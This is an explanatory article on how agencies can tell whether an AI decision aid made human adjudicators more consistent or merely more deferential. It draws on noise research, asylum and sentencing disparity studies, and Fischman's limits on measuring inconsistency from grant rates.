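# How to tell whether an AI aid has made human deciders more consistent or only more deferential

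## What is the difference between a consistency gain and abdication?

Courts, benefits agencies and hospitals divide large numbers of similar cases among many people, who often reach different results on the same facts. One benefits officer would pay a claim that another would refuse. A decision aid is anything, from a written guideline to an AI model, that informs or recommends a decision a person still makes, and that person is the decider. One stated purpose of decision aids is to reduce these differences. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) argues that algorithms eliminate unwanted variation in judgment, and to that extent prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. But this claim is about the algorithm's own output. Where a person still decides, the variation disappears only if people follow the output, and they can follow it for good or bad reasons.

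Suppose two officers who read the same file used to reach different results about a third of the time, and almost never do now that their office has adopted an AI aid. The aid may have removed arbitrary differences, because officers who used to overlook a rule or misread a date now look at the same points before they decide. Or the officers may have stopped deciding and simply press "accept". Their manager cannot tell from the rate of agreement which happened.

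A trial in Colorado came close to this situation. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with the US Department of Labor and the state's labor department on a tool for staff who decide unemployment claims. The tool suggested points to follow up with the claimant or the former employer and drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. In a randomised trial on real past cases, adjudicators rated the tool highly, but those who used it did no better in quality or efficiency than colleagues who worked without it. The researchers add that the tool may have reduced the variance between adjudicators. If so, their work became more alike but no better. Perhaps they dropped personal habits of questioning that never affected the result, or perhaps they accepted the drafts as written. The researchers also logged how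 adjudicators edited the AI's text, and such records could help show which happened, which agreement alone cannot do.

### Noise and bias

The usual terms for this sort of disagreement come from *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and Sunstein. Noise is unwanted variation in judgments of the same case, and bias is error in a common direction. If every officer in an agency undervalues medical evidence from small clinics, the agency has a bias, even if its officers agree perfectly.

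Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise into three kinds:

- Level noise is a difference in overall severity. One judge hands down longer sentences than another across the board.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how people respond to particular features of a case. One officer is hard on claimants who quit their jobs and lenient with those who file late, and a colleague does the reverse, though the two may grant the same share of claims overall.
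- Occasion noise is one person's variation from day to day. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony gave the example of criminal sentences that vary with the outside temperature.

*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to cancer treatment, measures total error as the average of the squared errors, which equals bias squared plus noise squared. It splits noise squared into level noise squared plus pattern noise squared, and counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise.

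Whether removing noise reduces total error depends on where the judgments end up. Suppose three officers assess the weekly payment due to an injured worker. The correct sum is $100, and they award $110, $120 and $130. Their average error is $20, so bias squared is 400. The scatter of the awards around their own average adds about 67 for noise, which brings the total to about 467. An aid that moves all three officers to $120 removes the noise and lowers the total to 400. An aid that moves all three to $130 also removes the noise but raises the total to 900.

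*Noise* makes the related point that noise implies error but its absence does not rule out error, and *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* repeats this for the courtroom. If two officers disagree on a case with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree.

### Two routes to agreement

Inconsistency is the probability that two deciders would reach different results in the same case. A consistency gain occurs when inconsistency falls because arbitrary differences are removed while deciders still judge each case. A decider abdicates by adopting the aid's output without making a judgment of their own that could have changed the result.

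The most important words in that definition are "could have changed". An officer who reads every file but would accept the recommendation whatever the file contained has abdicated. Another officer may accept a hundred recommendations in a row and still be judging, if a contrary medical report in any of those files would have stopped her. A log of accepted recommendations looks the same for both. Observers can see overrides, which are decisions that depart from the aid's recommendation. Overrides alone prove little, because an officer can also reject good advice. A corrective override is one that departs from a wrong recommendation.

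Abdication is related to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. The report cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people on an annotation task, in which participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Automation bias comes in degrees, and someone subject to it may still catch a glaring mistake. Abdication is closer to what Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call "cognitive surrender", which means accepting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, and keeps reasoning about the whole.

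### Two offices with the same aid

Suppose two officers decide the same 100 cases, each with one correct result. Unaided, each officer errs on 20 cases, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them errs. Each officer errs alone on 16 cases (20 × 0.8), so they disagree on about 32. On 4 more cases they agree on the wrong result.

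Two such offices now install the same aid, which errs on 10 of the 100 cases. In the checking office, officers accept all the correct advice and each independently catches half of the aid's errors, so each errs on 5 cases. They disagree when one catches an error that the other misses, which happens on about 5 of the 10. In the deferring office, officers accept all the advice, so they err on the same 10 cases and never disagree.

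Suppose the aid then gets worse until it errs on 30 cases, perhaps because the law has changed or a new kind of claim has started to arrive, but the officers keep the same habits.

| | Errors per officer | Cases on which the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 20 | 32 |
| Checking office, aid errs on 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Deferring office, aid errs on 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Checking office, aid errs on 30 | 15 | 15 |
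| Deferring office, aid errs on 30 | 30 | 0 |

Before the aid decays, disagreement falls from 32 cases to 5 in the checking office and to none in the deferring office. A manager who saw only those figures would prefer the deferring office, even though its officers make twice as many mistakes. The checking office still has 5 disagreements because its officers catch errors, but not always the same ones. If a supervisor pressed them to eliminate those disagreements, the easiest way to comply would be to accept whatever the aid recommends.

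A low rate of disagreement would not by itself show which office is worse either. If the two checking officers each caught nine of the aid's ten errors, they would disagree on about 2 cases and err on 1 each. If they each caught only one of the ten, they would still disagree on about 2 cases but would err on 9 each.

Deference at first halved the officers' errors, from 20 to 10, so a before-and-after comparison of accuracy would have shown an improvement. But the deferring office gave up its check on the aid, and that loss becomes visible only when the aid decays. Its officers then err on 30 cases, ten more than they did with no aid, while the checking officers err on 15, still fewer than at the start. The checking office also gets a warning, because its disagreements triple and each officer's overrides rise from 5 to 15, while both numbers stay the same in the deferring office.

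The example favors the checkers by assuming that they never reject good advice. Suppose each of them also wrongly overrode 5 of the aid's 90 correct recommendations. Each would then err on 10 cases, the same number as the deferring officers, and they would disagree with each other on about 14. Checking is worthwhile only when corrective overrides outnumber harmful ones, or when the aid might get worse without anyone noticing.

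Shaw and Nave created something like the deferring office in a laboratory. They gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half the trials.

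Shaw and Nave count following a wrong answer as surrender, which probably overstates how often people surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people working alone already missed more than half of the puzzles, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake by themselves. The drop of 14 percentage points below the unaided score is the safer measure of the harm.

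### When following the aid is justified

People constantly rely on better-informed sources, and a patient who accepts a cardiologist's reading of a scan has done nothing wrong. The philosophical defence of this practice is the track-record argument, which Lange (2025) applies to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If a source reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict risks making you less accurate, so you should replace your reasons with its verdict. Sunstein gives similar practical advice, that algorithms are most useful where people are more likely to err and the algorithm is less likely to, according to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). An officer who would err on 20 of 100 cases alone, and who can't tell which 10 of the aid's 100 recommendations are wrong, does best by accepting them all.

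Evidence suggests that many people are in roughly that officer's position. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it correctly disagreed with a person's first judgment, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person in about 34, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. People ended up right in 17 or 18 of the 34. Switching every time would have made them right in 21, so on these pooled averages, always deferring would have beaten people's own judgment about when to defer, though in some of the settings people with advice did outperform the AI alone.

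Berger and colleagues favour a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they differ. Both people form their judgments independently of the AI. In their comparison, this was more accurate on all ten datasets than showing people the AI's advice. The procedure requires a second person in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. It also left more of the AI's mistakes uncorrected than ordinary advice-taking did, but was more accurate overall because correct AI judgments were much more common than incorrect ones.

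Lange rejects the track-record argument as a complete guide. The system may lack facts that the user has. Its success can also make it seem infallible, and a user who replaces his own reasons with an unexplained output has no way to notice when the system fails. Lange proposes that users treat the output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, they would follow a system of proven reliability by default, unless the question lies outside its validated domain, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or the user has relevant reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. He thinks few current systems are reliable enough to justify even this default.

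Researchers differ on how to describe someone who accepts everything from a very good tool. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that such a person may perform well but is merely complying, because appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Shaw and Nave use a harsher word, surrender, but grant that deferring to a statistically superior system can be optimal. Separating the accuracy of decisions from the ability to check the tool resolves much of this dispute. Accepting everything can be the most accurate policy today and still leave an office with no way to find out when that stops being true.

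A considered policy of deference therefore has to be checked in some other way. In a hypothetical third office, the officers also accept everything, but they do so because their agency measured the aid's errors at 10 and their own at 20. Every quarter the agency tests the aid again on a sample of cases whose answers it has established by other means. The office's figures are identical to those of the deferring office until the agency finds that the aid has worsened to 30 errors and tells its officers to decide unaided. They then return to 20 errors each and 32 disagreements, so in this office the rise in disagreement is an improvement.

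The fallback assumes the officers can still do the work. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Officers who have accepted every recommendation for two years may now err on more than 20 cases, so the agency has to measure their unaided accuracy again, as well as the aid's accuracy.

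## How much do adjudicators disagree about similar cases?

To measure how an AI aid changed disagreement among its staff, an agency has to know how much they disagreed beforehand. Researchers measure this in two ways. In a random-assignment comparison, clerks or a computer distribute incoming cases by chance, and researchers compare how often each decider grants a claim or sends someone to prison. In a same-file study, also called a noise audit, many deciders judge the same case, and researchers compare their answers.

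Random assignment gives each decider roughly the same mix of strong and weak claims, provided each gets enough of them. If one officer then grants 20% of her claims and another grants 70%, the gap comes from the officers. This method uses real decisions that agencies already record. But only one person decides each case, so researchers can compare grant rates but never see two people disagree about the same case. Two officers who each grant half their claims might favour the same claimants or opposite ones. The legal scholar Joshua Fischman shows in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* that rates alone give only a minimum and a maximum for inconsistency.

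A same-file study shows disagreement directly, but under artificial conditions. Fischman cites critics who point out that judges answering a questionnaire hear no advocates, write no opinion and affect nobody's life. Some judges may also refuse to take part if they suspect the results will support reforms they dislike. If each judge reads each file only once, the study can't separate occasion noise, such as the effect of that day's mood, from lasting differences of view.

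### Fifty judges and the same files

In the early 1970s, US federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. To study how they used that freedom, Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, sent 50 trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the crime and the offender. Twenty of the reports came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and the organisers chose them to resemble the judges' ordinary work. Over six weeks, the judges passed roughly as many sentences as they normally would in half a year.

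In a case of extortion and racketeering, sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more and twelve gave 8 years or less, so a few outliers don't explain the range. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges split on whether to send the offender to prison. They still split in 12 cases if we ignore the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each. In each of those 12 cases, at least six judges were on each side, so two judges picked at random would have disagreed about prison more than a fifth of the time.

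Only three of the 50 judges were consistently severe or consistently lenient. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges from harshest to most lenient in each of 13 cases and averaged each judge's ranks. Twenty-nine judges had an average within three places of the midpoint, but 26 of them had given one of the ten harshest sentences in at least one case and one of the ten most lenient in another.

These judges showed a little level noise and a great deal of pattern noise, in the terms Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein later introduced. This matters for every study that compares rates, because a researcher who saw only the average severity of those 29 judges would have concluded that they largely agreed, when they differed sharply about individual defendants.

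The pattern was also hard to explain. Experienced judges disagreed about as much as recent appointees. Courts in Brooklyn were perhaps a little harsher than the others, but sentences depended much more on the judge than on the district. In ten further cases, the researchers gave half the judges a slightly altered file, for example one in which the defendant had gone to trial instead of pleading guilty. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of these features, but settling those disagreements would hardly have narrowed the range of sentences.

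Two of the ten cases tested something close to a decision aid. Half the judges received a sentence recommendation from a fictitious probation officer, and the other half received the same file without one. Judges who saw the recommendation chose that sentence slightly more often than those who didn't, but the difference could have been due to chance. With about 25 judges in each group, the statistical test could generally detect only gaps of around 40 percentage points or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The judges also had no reason to trust a stranger, and they might have listened to an officer whose work they knew.

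Partridge and Eldridge concluded that their experiment gave a reasonably good picture of what happened in court, except in Brooklyn, where judges normally consulted two colleagues before passing sentence but did not do so for the study. They conceded that judges probably took less care when nobody would go to prison, and a few of the sentences the judges gave were unlawful, which could have exaggerated the disagreement. The experiment could also have understated it, because every judge read the same description of the offender, whereas in real life two probation officers may describe similar people quite differently. When the researchers looked separately at eight cases of a kind that nearly all the judges handled regularly, they found much the same range of disagreement.

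### Asylum claims

The best-known comparison of randomly assigned cases is *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), a study of asylum decisions in the United States. It draws on about 133,000 decisions by asylum officers, who interview applicants first, and 140,000 by immigration judges, who hear many of the refused claims afresh. Within each office, clerks assign cases to officers at random. The study included only nationalities with many applicants and a nationwide grant rate of at least 30%, and often compared applicants from a single country, to avoid comparing an officer who sees mostly strong claims with one who sees mostly weak ones.

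In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68%. One officer there had decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none.

The gap between the highest and lowest grant rates can mislead, because it tends to grow with the number of people compared. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues therefore also counted outliers, meaning officers whose grant rate was more than 50% above or below their own office's average. The offices differed greatly on this measure, as these five examples show. The cut-offs in the third column are calculated from the averages.

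| Asylum office | Average grant rate | An officer is an outlier below or above | Share of officers who are outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region D | 62% | 31% or 93% | 2% |
| Region A | 35% | 17.5% or 52.5% | 6% |
| Region G | 38% | 19% or 57% | 35% |
| Region E | 26% | 13% or 39% | 18% |
| Region H | 26% | 13% or 39% | 51% |

The measure makes offices that grant more claims look more consistent. An officer in Region D could grant from 31% to 93% of claims without counting as an outlier, while one in Region H had to stay between 13% and 39%. But this can't fully explain the differences between regions. Regions E and H had the same average grant rate and the same cut-offs, yet Region H had nearly three times the share of outliers. Regions A and G also had similar averages but very different results.

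Luck accounts for some of the outliers too. In Region H, the average grant rate for Chinese applicants was 15%, so an officer became an outlier below 7.5% or above 22.5%. An officer whose true rate was exactly 15%, and who had decided only 25 Chinese cases, the minimum for inclusion, would still land outside those limits about a quarter of the time. But 31 of the 52 officers did, and many of them must have had far more than 25 cases, so luck would have affected their rates less. An officer who granted claims at the office's average rate would have granted about 41 of the 273 that one officer refused.

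Two decades later, individual judges still differed just as widely. Over the six years to September 2024, one judge in San Francisco denied 1.3% of asylum claims and another denied 91.6%, according to Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges*, which reprints figures from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that publishes judges' records. These figures are harder to interpret than those in *Refugee Roulette* because they combine all nationalities and six years of changing law. If two judges treated every claim alike but one decided most of her cases in a year when the law was more generous, she would still appear more lenient.

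Since then the national grant rate has fallen sharply. It was 38.2% in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later, according to TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), and 5.5% by June 2026, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Rates this low leave little room for disagreement. Two judges who each grant 38% of claims could disagree on as many as 76% of them, but two who each grant 5.5% can disagree on 11% at most. Any resulting drop in inconsistency would not show that judges now read claims more carefully.

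### Disability claims and mammograms

Other kinds of case show similar disagreement, even though asylum is unusual in its frightened applicants, scarce documentary evidence and strong political feelings. Fischman lists a 1978 study of Social Security disability hearings, by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw and colleagues, among those that documented substantial disparities. That same year, the Social Security Administration defended its new "vocational grid", a table that helps determine whether a claimant can work, partly by arguing that it would make adjudicators more consistent.

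Judges continued to disagree after the grid was introduced. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that a typical disability claimant's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which administrative law judge heard the appeal. The estimate adjusted for recorded differences between claimants and between hearing offices, but could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

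Medicine offers a cleaner test, because doctors often learn later who was ill. In a 1994 study of mammograms, Joann Elmore and colleagues asked ten radiologists to read the same 150 sets of images. Individual radiologists recommended immediate further tests for 74% to 96% of the women who had breast cancer and 11% to 65% of those who did not. Because the researchers knew which women had cancer, they could measure each radiologist's accuracy as well as how much the radiologists disagreed. Nobody can measure accuracy this way for most asylum claims, since the authorities rarely find out what happened to the people they sent home.

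### How much of the difference is arbitrary?

Two grant rates may differ simply because the deciders saw different cases. In 2000–2004, Chinese applicants won 7% of their claims before the immigration court in Atlanta and 76% in Orlando. Applicants do not settle in cities at random, so this gap could partly reflect differences in their claims. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues considered whether false claims were more common among migrants from certain parts of China who settled in the same American regions. They doubted that this could explain a fivefold difference between asylum offices, partly because grant rates for applicants from Armenia, a far smaller country, also varied across three regions, at 57%, 37% and 23%.

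Comparisons inside one office mostly avoid this problem, but some immigration courts send all unaccompanied children to a particular judge, and a case that returns to court usually goes back to the judge who heard it before. Detention matters more. Immigration lawyer Emma Tuohy told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that denials had always been higher among detained applicants, so a judge who hears mainly detainees will look harsh. *Refugee Roulette* removed as many detained cases as it could from the court data. In *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, the legal scholar Margaret Taylor (2008) praises such choices and accepts that the merits of the cases can't explain the disparities. She is less persuaded by the study's attempt to explain them through judges' characteristics. For example, female judges granted asylum more often, but they also had different careers, and the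 study did not separate the effects of gender and career.

Comparisons over time are weaker still. TRAC reports that of 130 immigration judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share at the end than at the start, by 33 percentage points on average. The judges may have changed their minds or feared for their jobs, but the law also changed. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), written from a practitioner's point of view, attributes much of the rise in denials to two rule changes that affect people who arrived at the Mexican border. A judge who denies more claims because she is applying a stricter rule to a new group of claimants is not being inconsistent.

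Local policy is harder to classify. Every asylum office trains its staff weekly, and a supervisor reviews each decision. In some offices this seems to have produced a common standard. In Region C, for instance, 9% of officers were outliers across all the nationalities studied. But the average grant rate for Chinese applicants was 15% in Region H and 72% in Region C. Following the office's approach is not arbitrary from an officer's point of view, but it may well be from the applicant's, because both offices apply the same national law and her address shouldn't decide whether she is a refugee.

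Some disagreement may also come from differences in knowledge. An officer who has studied a country for years might recognise a forged document, or a genuine threat, that colleagues overlook. Region C may provide an example. Its officers were fairly consistent overall, but 15 of the 39 who regularly handled Indian claims were outliers on those claims, with grant rates from 3% to 88%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers disagreed about how much persecution or fraud there was. If so, some were closer to the truth than others. An applicant's outcome still depended on which officer got the case, but an agency that pushed everyone towards the average would pull the best-informed officers away from the right answer. The agency would do better to find out which officers were right and teach the others what they knew.

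Some of the remaining disagreement may be permissible, because the law is loose. Keith, Holmes and Miller (2013), in *Explaining the Divergence in Asylum Grant Rates among Immigration Judges*, stress that both the facts and the legal standards in asylum cases are vague, and that judges must work out for themselves what terms such as "persecution" and "well-founded fear" mean. Two careful judges could then reach different results without either making a mistake. This vagueness might excuse much of the disagreement about borderline claims, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the gap between the Miami judges who granted 5% and 88% of claims by people from one country.

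Other differences cannot be justified. American asylum judges were 19% less likely to grant a claim if they had approved the previous two, although those approvals have no bearing on the strength of the next claim. Slaw's *Variability in Judgments* repeats this example from *Noise*.

None of these studies gives a single percentage for how much of the disagreement is arbitrary. The strongest evidence of arbitrary disagreement comes from comparisons of deciders in the same office, over the same years, on claims from one country. The gaps between deciders remain large in those comparisons. The evidence is weaker for differences between regions, and weakest for changes from one year to the next.

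### Should an agency try to remove it?

In *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order* (1973), Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, argued that judges held almost unchecked power over other people's liberty. The law set the maximum penalty but gave them very little guidance on choosing a sentence below it, and they seldom had to explain their choice. Frankel thought a country that claims to live under law couldn't let a prison term depend on the judge's personality. He wanted a permanent commission to study sentencing and write rules for it.

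Frankel's book relied largely on anecdotes. But he also chaired the subcommittee of judges and lawyers that organised the 1974 experiment, and he wrote in his foreword to the results that he hoped they would encourage proposals for reform. According to Fischman, such studies of disparity and arguments like Frankel's provided much of the motivation for the later federal sentencing guidelines.

Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, took the opposite side in *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, his response to *Refugee Roulette*. He did not deny that the disparities were unjust, but he concluded that an agency sometimes can't achieve substantial consistency without sacrificing too much. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (2008), his main worry was that politicians would respond by restricting the adjudicators, perhaps by firing those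 whom officials considered outliers, which would further reduce the little independence immigration judges had.

Differences in grant rates do not show which judges are wrong. Fischman points out that if a court's judges all make the same mistakes, a new judge who decides every case correctly reduces errors but increases inconsistency. An official who looked only at the rates would probably want to remove the new judge.

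Removals like those Legomsky feared have since taken place, though consistency was not the stated reason. The New York immigration judges whom the Trump administration fired on 1 December 2025 had granted asylum 85.5% of the time on average (Schuettler, 2025, *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*). That was more than 20 percentage points above the New York average before Trump took office. Dismissing the judges who grant asylum most often can narrow the spread of grant rates in a court even if the remaining judges decide cases exactly as before.

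Frankel and Legomsky disagree less than they seem to. Frankel wanted common rules, and Legomsky objected above all to pressure on individual adjudicators. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also rejected quotas for grants, and recommended better training and stronger, more independent review on appeal. Taylor doubts that the tension will go away, because the supervision that lets an agency keep its decisions consistent and accurate also threatens its adjudicators' independence.

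The 1974 experiment offers a practical reason, at least in sentencing, to prefer rules to dismissing judges. Partridge and Eldridge found that leaving out the few consistently harsh or lenient judges would not have reduced the disparity much, because most of it came from judges whose average severity was unremarkable.

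## What does a narrower spread of decisions prove?

An agency can most easily judge a new decision aid by checking whether officers' grant rates have moved closer together, because it already has the figures. Those figures measure spread, or how far officers' overall decision rates differ. But the agency wanted the aid to reduce inconsistency, or disagreement about the same case, and grant rates give only a minimum and a maximum for that. Fischman worked out both limits in a 2014 article, and they are often far apart.

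### What two grant rates reveal

In one of Fischman's examples, one judge would grant 20% of a set of cases and another would grant 35% of the same set. In every 100 cases, they would make 55 grants between them. That total counts a case twice if both judges would grant it. Since they agree on those cases, the number of disagreements is 55 minus twice the number of cases that both would grant.

The grant rates do not reveal the overlap. It can be as high as 20, if the more lenient judge would grant everything the stricter one would, and the two then disagree on 15 cases. It can also be zero, if they would grant entirely different cases, and they then disagree on 55. (A draft of the article puts this upper figure at 45%, but that is the share of cases both judges would refuse. Fischman's formula gives 55%.)

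For any two judges with grant rates p and q, inconsistency is at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. The upper limit is 2 − p − q when the rates add up to more than 100%, because the judges must then grant some of the same cases. If one judge grants 60 of 100 cases and another grants 70 of the same 100, they have at least 30 grants in common, so they disagree on at most 70.

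Fischman applies the formula to two justices of the US Supreme Court. Because they vote on the same cases, he can also count how often they disagreed. From 2000 to 2009, Clarence Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Ruth Bader Ginsburg 62%. With these rates, they could have disagreed in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases. They actually disagreed in 41%, with Ginsburg alone taking the liberal side in 37% and Thomas alone in 4%. If their votes had been unrelated, they would have disagreed in about 55%.

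### Strict judges are not always strict

The minimum was fairly close to the true figure for Thomas and Ginsburg, but as an estimate it is exact only if the stricter judge never grants a case that the more lenient one would refuse, a condition statisticians call monotonicity.

Many judges don't meet this condition. Henrik Sigstad studied more than 2,900 cases in Norway, Brazil and the United States in which several judges voted on the same facts. According to BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026), the condition failed in up to half of the cases where judges disagreed. Often the judge with the more lenient reputation voted for the tougher result.

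These reversals matter because they cancel out other disagreements in the grant rates. If a tenth of two judges' disagreements run in the unexpected direction, their inconsistency is 1.25 times the gap between their rates. The multiple rises to 2 if a quarter do, and to 5 if 40% do. If half do, the judges have identical grant rates however often they disagree.

Sigstad also found that judges who vote for a tougher sentence are still stricter on average than those who vote against it. This keeps the bias small when economists use the random assignment of judges to estimate the effects of prison, but it does not help an agency find out how often its officers disagree.

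The ordering can break down because deciders differ in skill as well as severity. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to this kind of research, cites an estimate that differences in skill account for about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency. A less skilled radiologist may both raise more false alarms than a colleague and miss illnesses the colleague would catch.

### A court of seven

For a larger court, Fischman averages inconsistency over every pair of judges. He imagines seven judges who grant 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50% and 60% of cases. Their minimum inconsistency is the average gap between two judges' grant rates, 21%. Inconsistency would be this low if all seven ranked the cases from strongest to weakest in the same order and differed only in how strong a case had to be for them to grant it.

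The maximum average disagreement between pairs of judges is 50.5%. It is lower than the average of the maximums for each pair, about 65%, because three judges can't all disagree with one another on a yes-or-no question. The court reaches 50.5% if the judges spread their grants as evenly as possible, so that either two or three of the seven would grant each case.

Judges who broadly agree about what makes a case strong could still disagree about most of the cases they decide. Fischman points out that the parties may settle the clearest cases before a judge sees them, which could leave only finely balanced cases for trial.

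### Before and after an aid

One officer in a benefits office grants 20% of claims, and another grants 50%. A year after the office introduces a decision aid, they grant 34% and 36%.

| | Grant rates | Spread | Lowest possible inconsistency | Highest possible inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% and 50% | 30 points | 30% | 70% |
| After | 34% and 36% | 2 points | 2% | 70% |

The spread has almost disappeared, but the highest possible rate of disagreement hasn't changed. Disagreement may have fallen from 70% of claims to 2%, or risen from 30% to 70%.

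The aid may have made the officers more consistent or led them to abdicate their judgment. The change may also have had little to do with the aid, if a manager told both officers that their grant rates were too far from the average. The strict officer might then have granted more claims and the lenient one fewer, each choosing which claims to treat differently. If their choices were unrelated, they would now disagree on about 46% of claims, which could be more than before. Equal grant rates do not prove that the office treats like cases alike.

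Grant rates could prove that disagreement had fallen in this office only if the highest possible rate of disagreement afterwards were below 30%. For that, the two officers would have to grant, on average, less than 15% of claims or more than 85%. US immigration judges have come close to refusing that large a share of asylum claims. Fischman warns that in most reforms the ranges of possible disagreement before and after will overlap, so nobody can tell from them whether inconsistency rose or fell.

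Luck can also change the recorded spread. If two officers would each grant half of all claims in the long run but decide only 50 claims each, their recorded grant rates will differ by about 8 percentage points on average. If they decide 200 claims each, the average gap shrinks to about 4 points. An aid that helped officers decide more claims in the same period could therefore narrow the spread without affecting their judgment. Fischman adjusts his estimates for this effect, and an agency should at least compare periods in which its officers decided similar numbers of claims.

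### How to narrow the range

An agency can learn more from its existing records by sorting claims into types. Fischman proposes calculating the limits on inconsistency for each type and averaging them. If two officers each grant half of all claims, their overall rates allow any level of inconsistency from 0 to 100%. Half the claims might come from people who quit their jobs and half from people who filed late. If one officer grants 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and the other does the reverse, they must disagree on at least 80% of claims. If both grant 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, they can disagree on at most 20%. Sorting never widens the range, but it doesn't narrow it if both officers grant half the claims in each group.

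*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual bail cases by pairing similar ones. When the same judge decided both cases, the decisions usually agreed 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the judge. When different judges decided them, the decisions agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce. Similar cases aren't identical, so some of the disagreements may have been justified. But differences the researchers missed should lower both figures, so each judge's agreement with himself is a useful benchmark for his agreement with colleagues.

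A same-file study would measure disagreement directly, but Fischman thinks sentencing councils provide more credible evidence, because their members separately recommend a sentence for a real offender before discussing the case. Appeal panels provide similar evidence, but appealed cases may be unusual, and judges who deliberate together often seek consensus, so panels may understate how much their members would have disagreed alone.

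*Judicial Errors* (Norris 2017) uses ordinary court records from Canada, where people whose refugee claims the government has rejected can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. One judge decides whether the claimant has an arguable case, and if so, a judge holds a full hearing. Norris compares first-round judges who let through the same share of claimants. If the claimants one judge lets through succeed more often at the full hearing, she is probably better at picking out strong cases.

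From many such comparisons, Norris estimated that two judges with the same approval rate would disagree about 13% of claimants. This is a lot, because the judges approved so few claims. An equally strict colleague would have rejected 58% of the claims that the average judge approved. These figures imply an approval rate of between 11% and 12%, and two judges who both approved that share could have disagreed about anywhere from none to about 23% of claimants. The judges also became much more consistent with experience, especially in their first year.

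The method works only if the judges in the two rounds form their views independently. If both relied on the same AI summary of the case, the second judge would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes, and the first would appear more reliable than she was.

### Agreement without accuracy

Officers who agree may still be wrong. In Fischman's example, a judge who is always right joins a court whose other judges all make the same mistakes. If there are two other judges and they decide every case wrongly, inconsistency is zero before the new judge arrives. Afterwards, two of the three pairs of judges disagree on every case, so inconsistency rises to 67%, even though the share of wrong decisions falls from 100% to 67%.

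If the court then replaced a second original judge with one who is always right, the error rate would fall to 33% but inconsistency would stay at 67%. Inconsistency would return to zero only when the last original judge was replaced too. An official who monitored only inconsistency would see it rise, stay high and then fall back to zero, while the court went from always wrong to always right.

Consistency still has some value of its own. Fischman notes that people can plan better if they can predict how judges will apply the law. He adds that equally deserving people can reasonably complain if one wins and the other loses because they drew different judges. Some legal theorists reply that the injustice is the wrong decision, and that the difference between the two outcomes is only evidence of it.

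### How much of the disagreement is error?

If two judges disagree about a case, either one of them is wrong or the case is indeterminate, meaning the rules or the evidence allow more than one acceptable result. We can't tell from grant rates how many cases are of each kind, but Fischman can calculate the smallest possible error rate for any assumed share of indeterminate cases.

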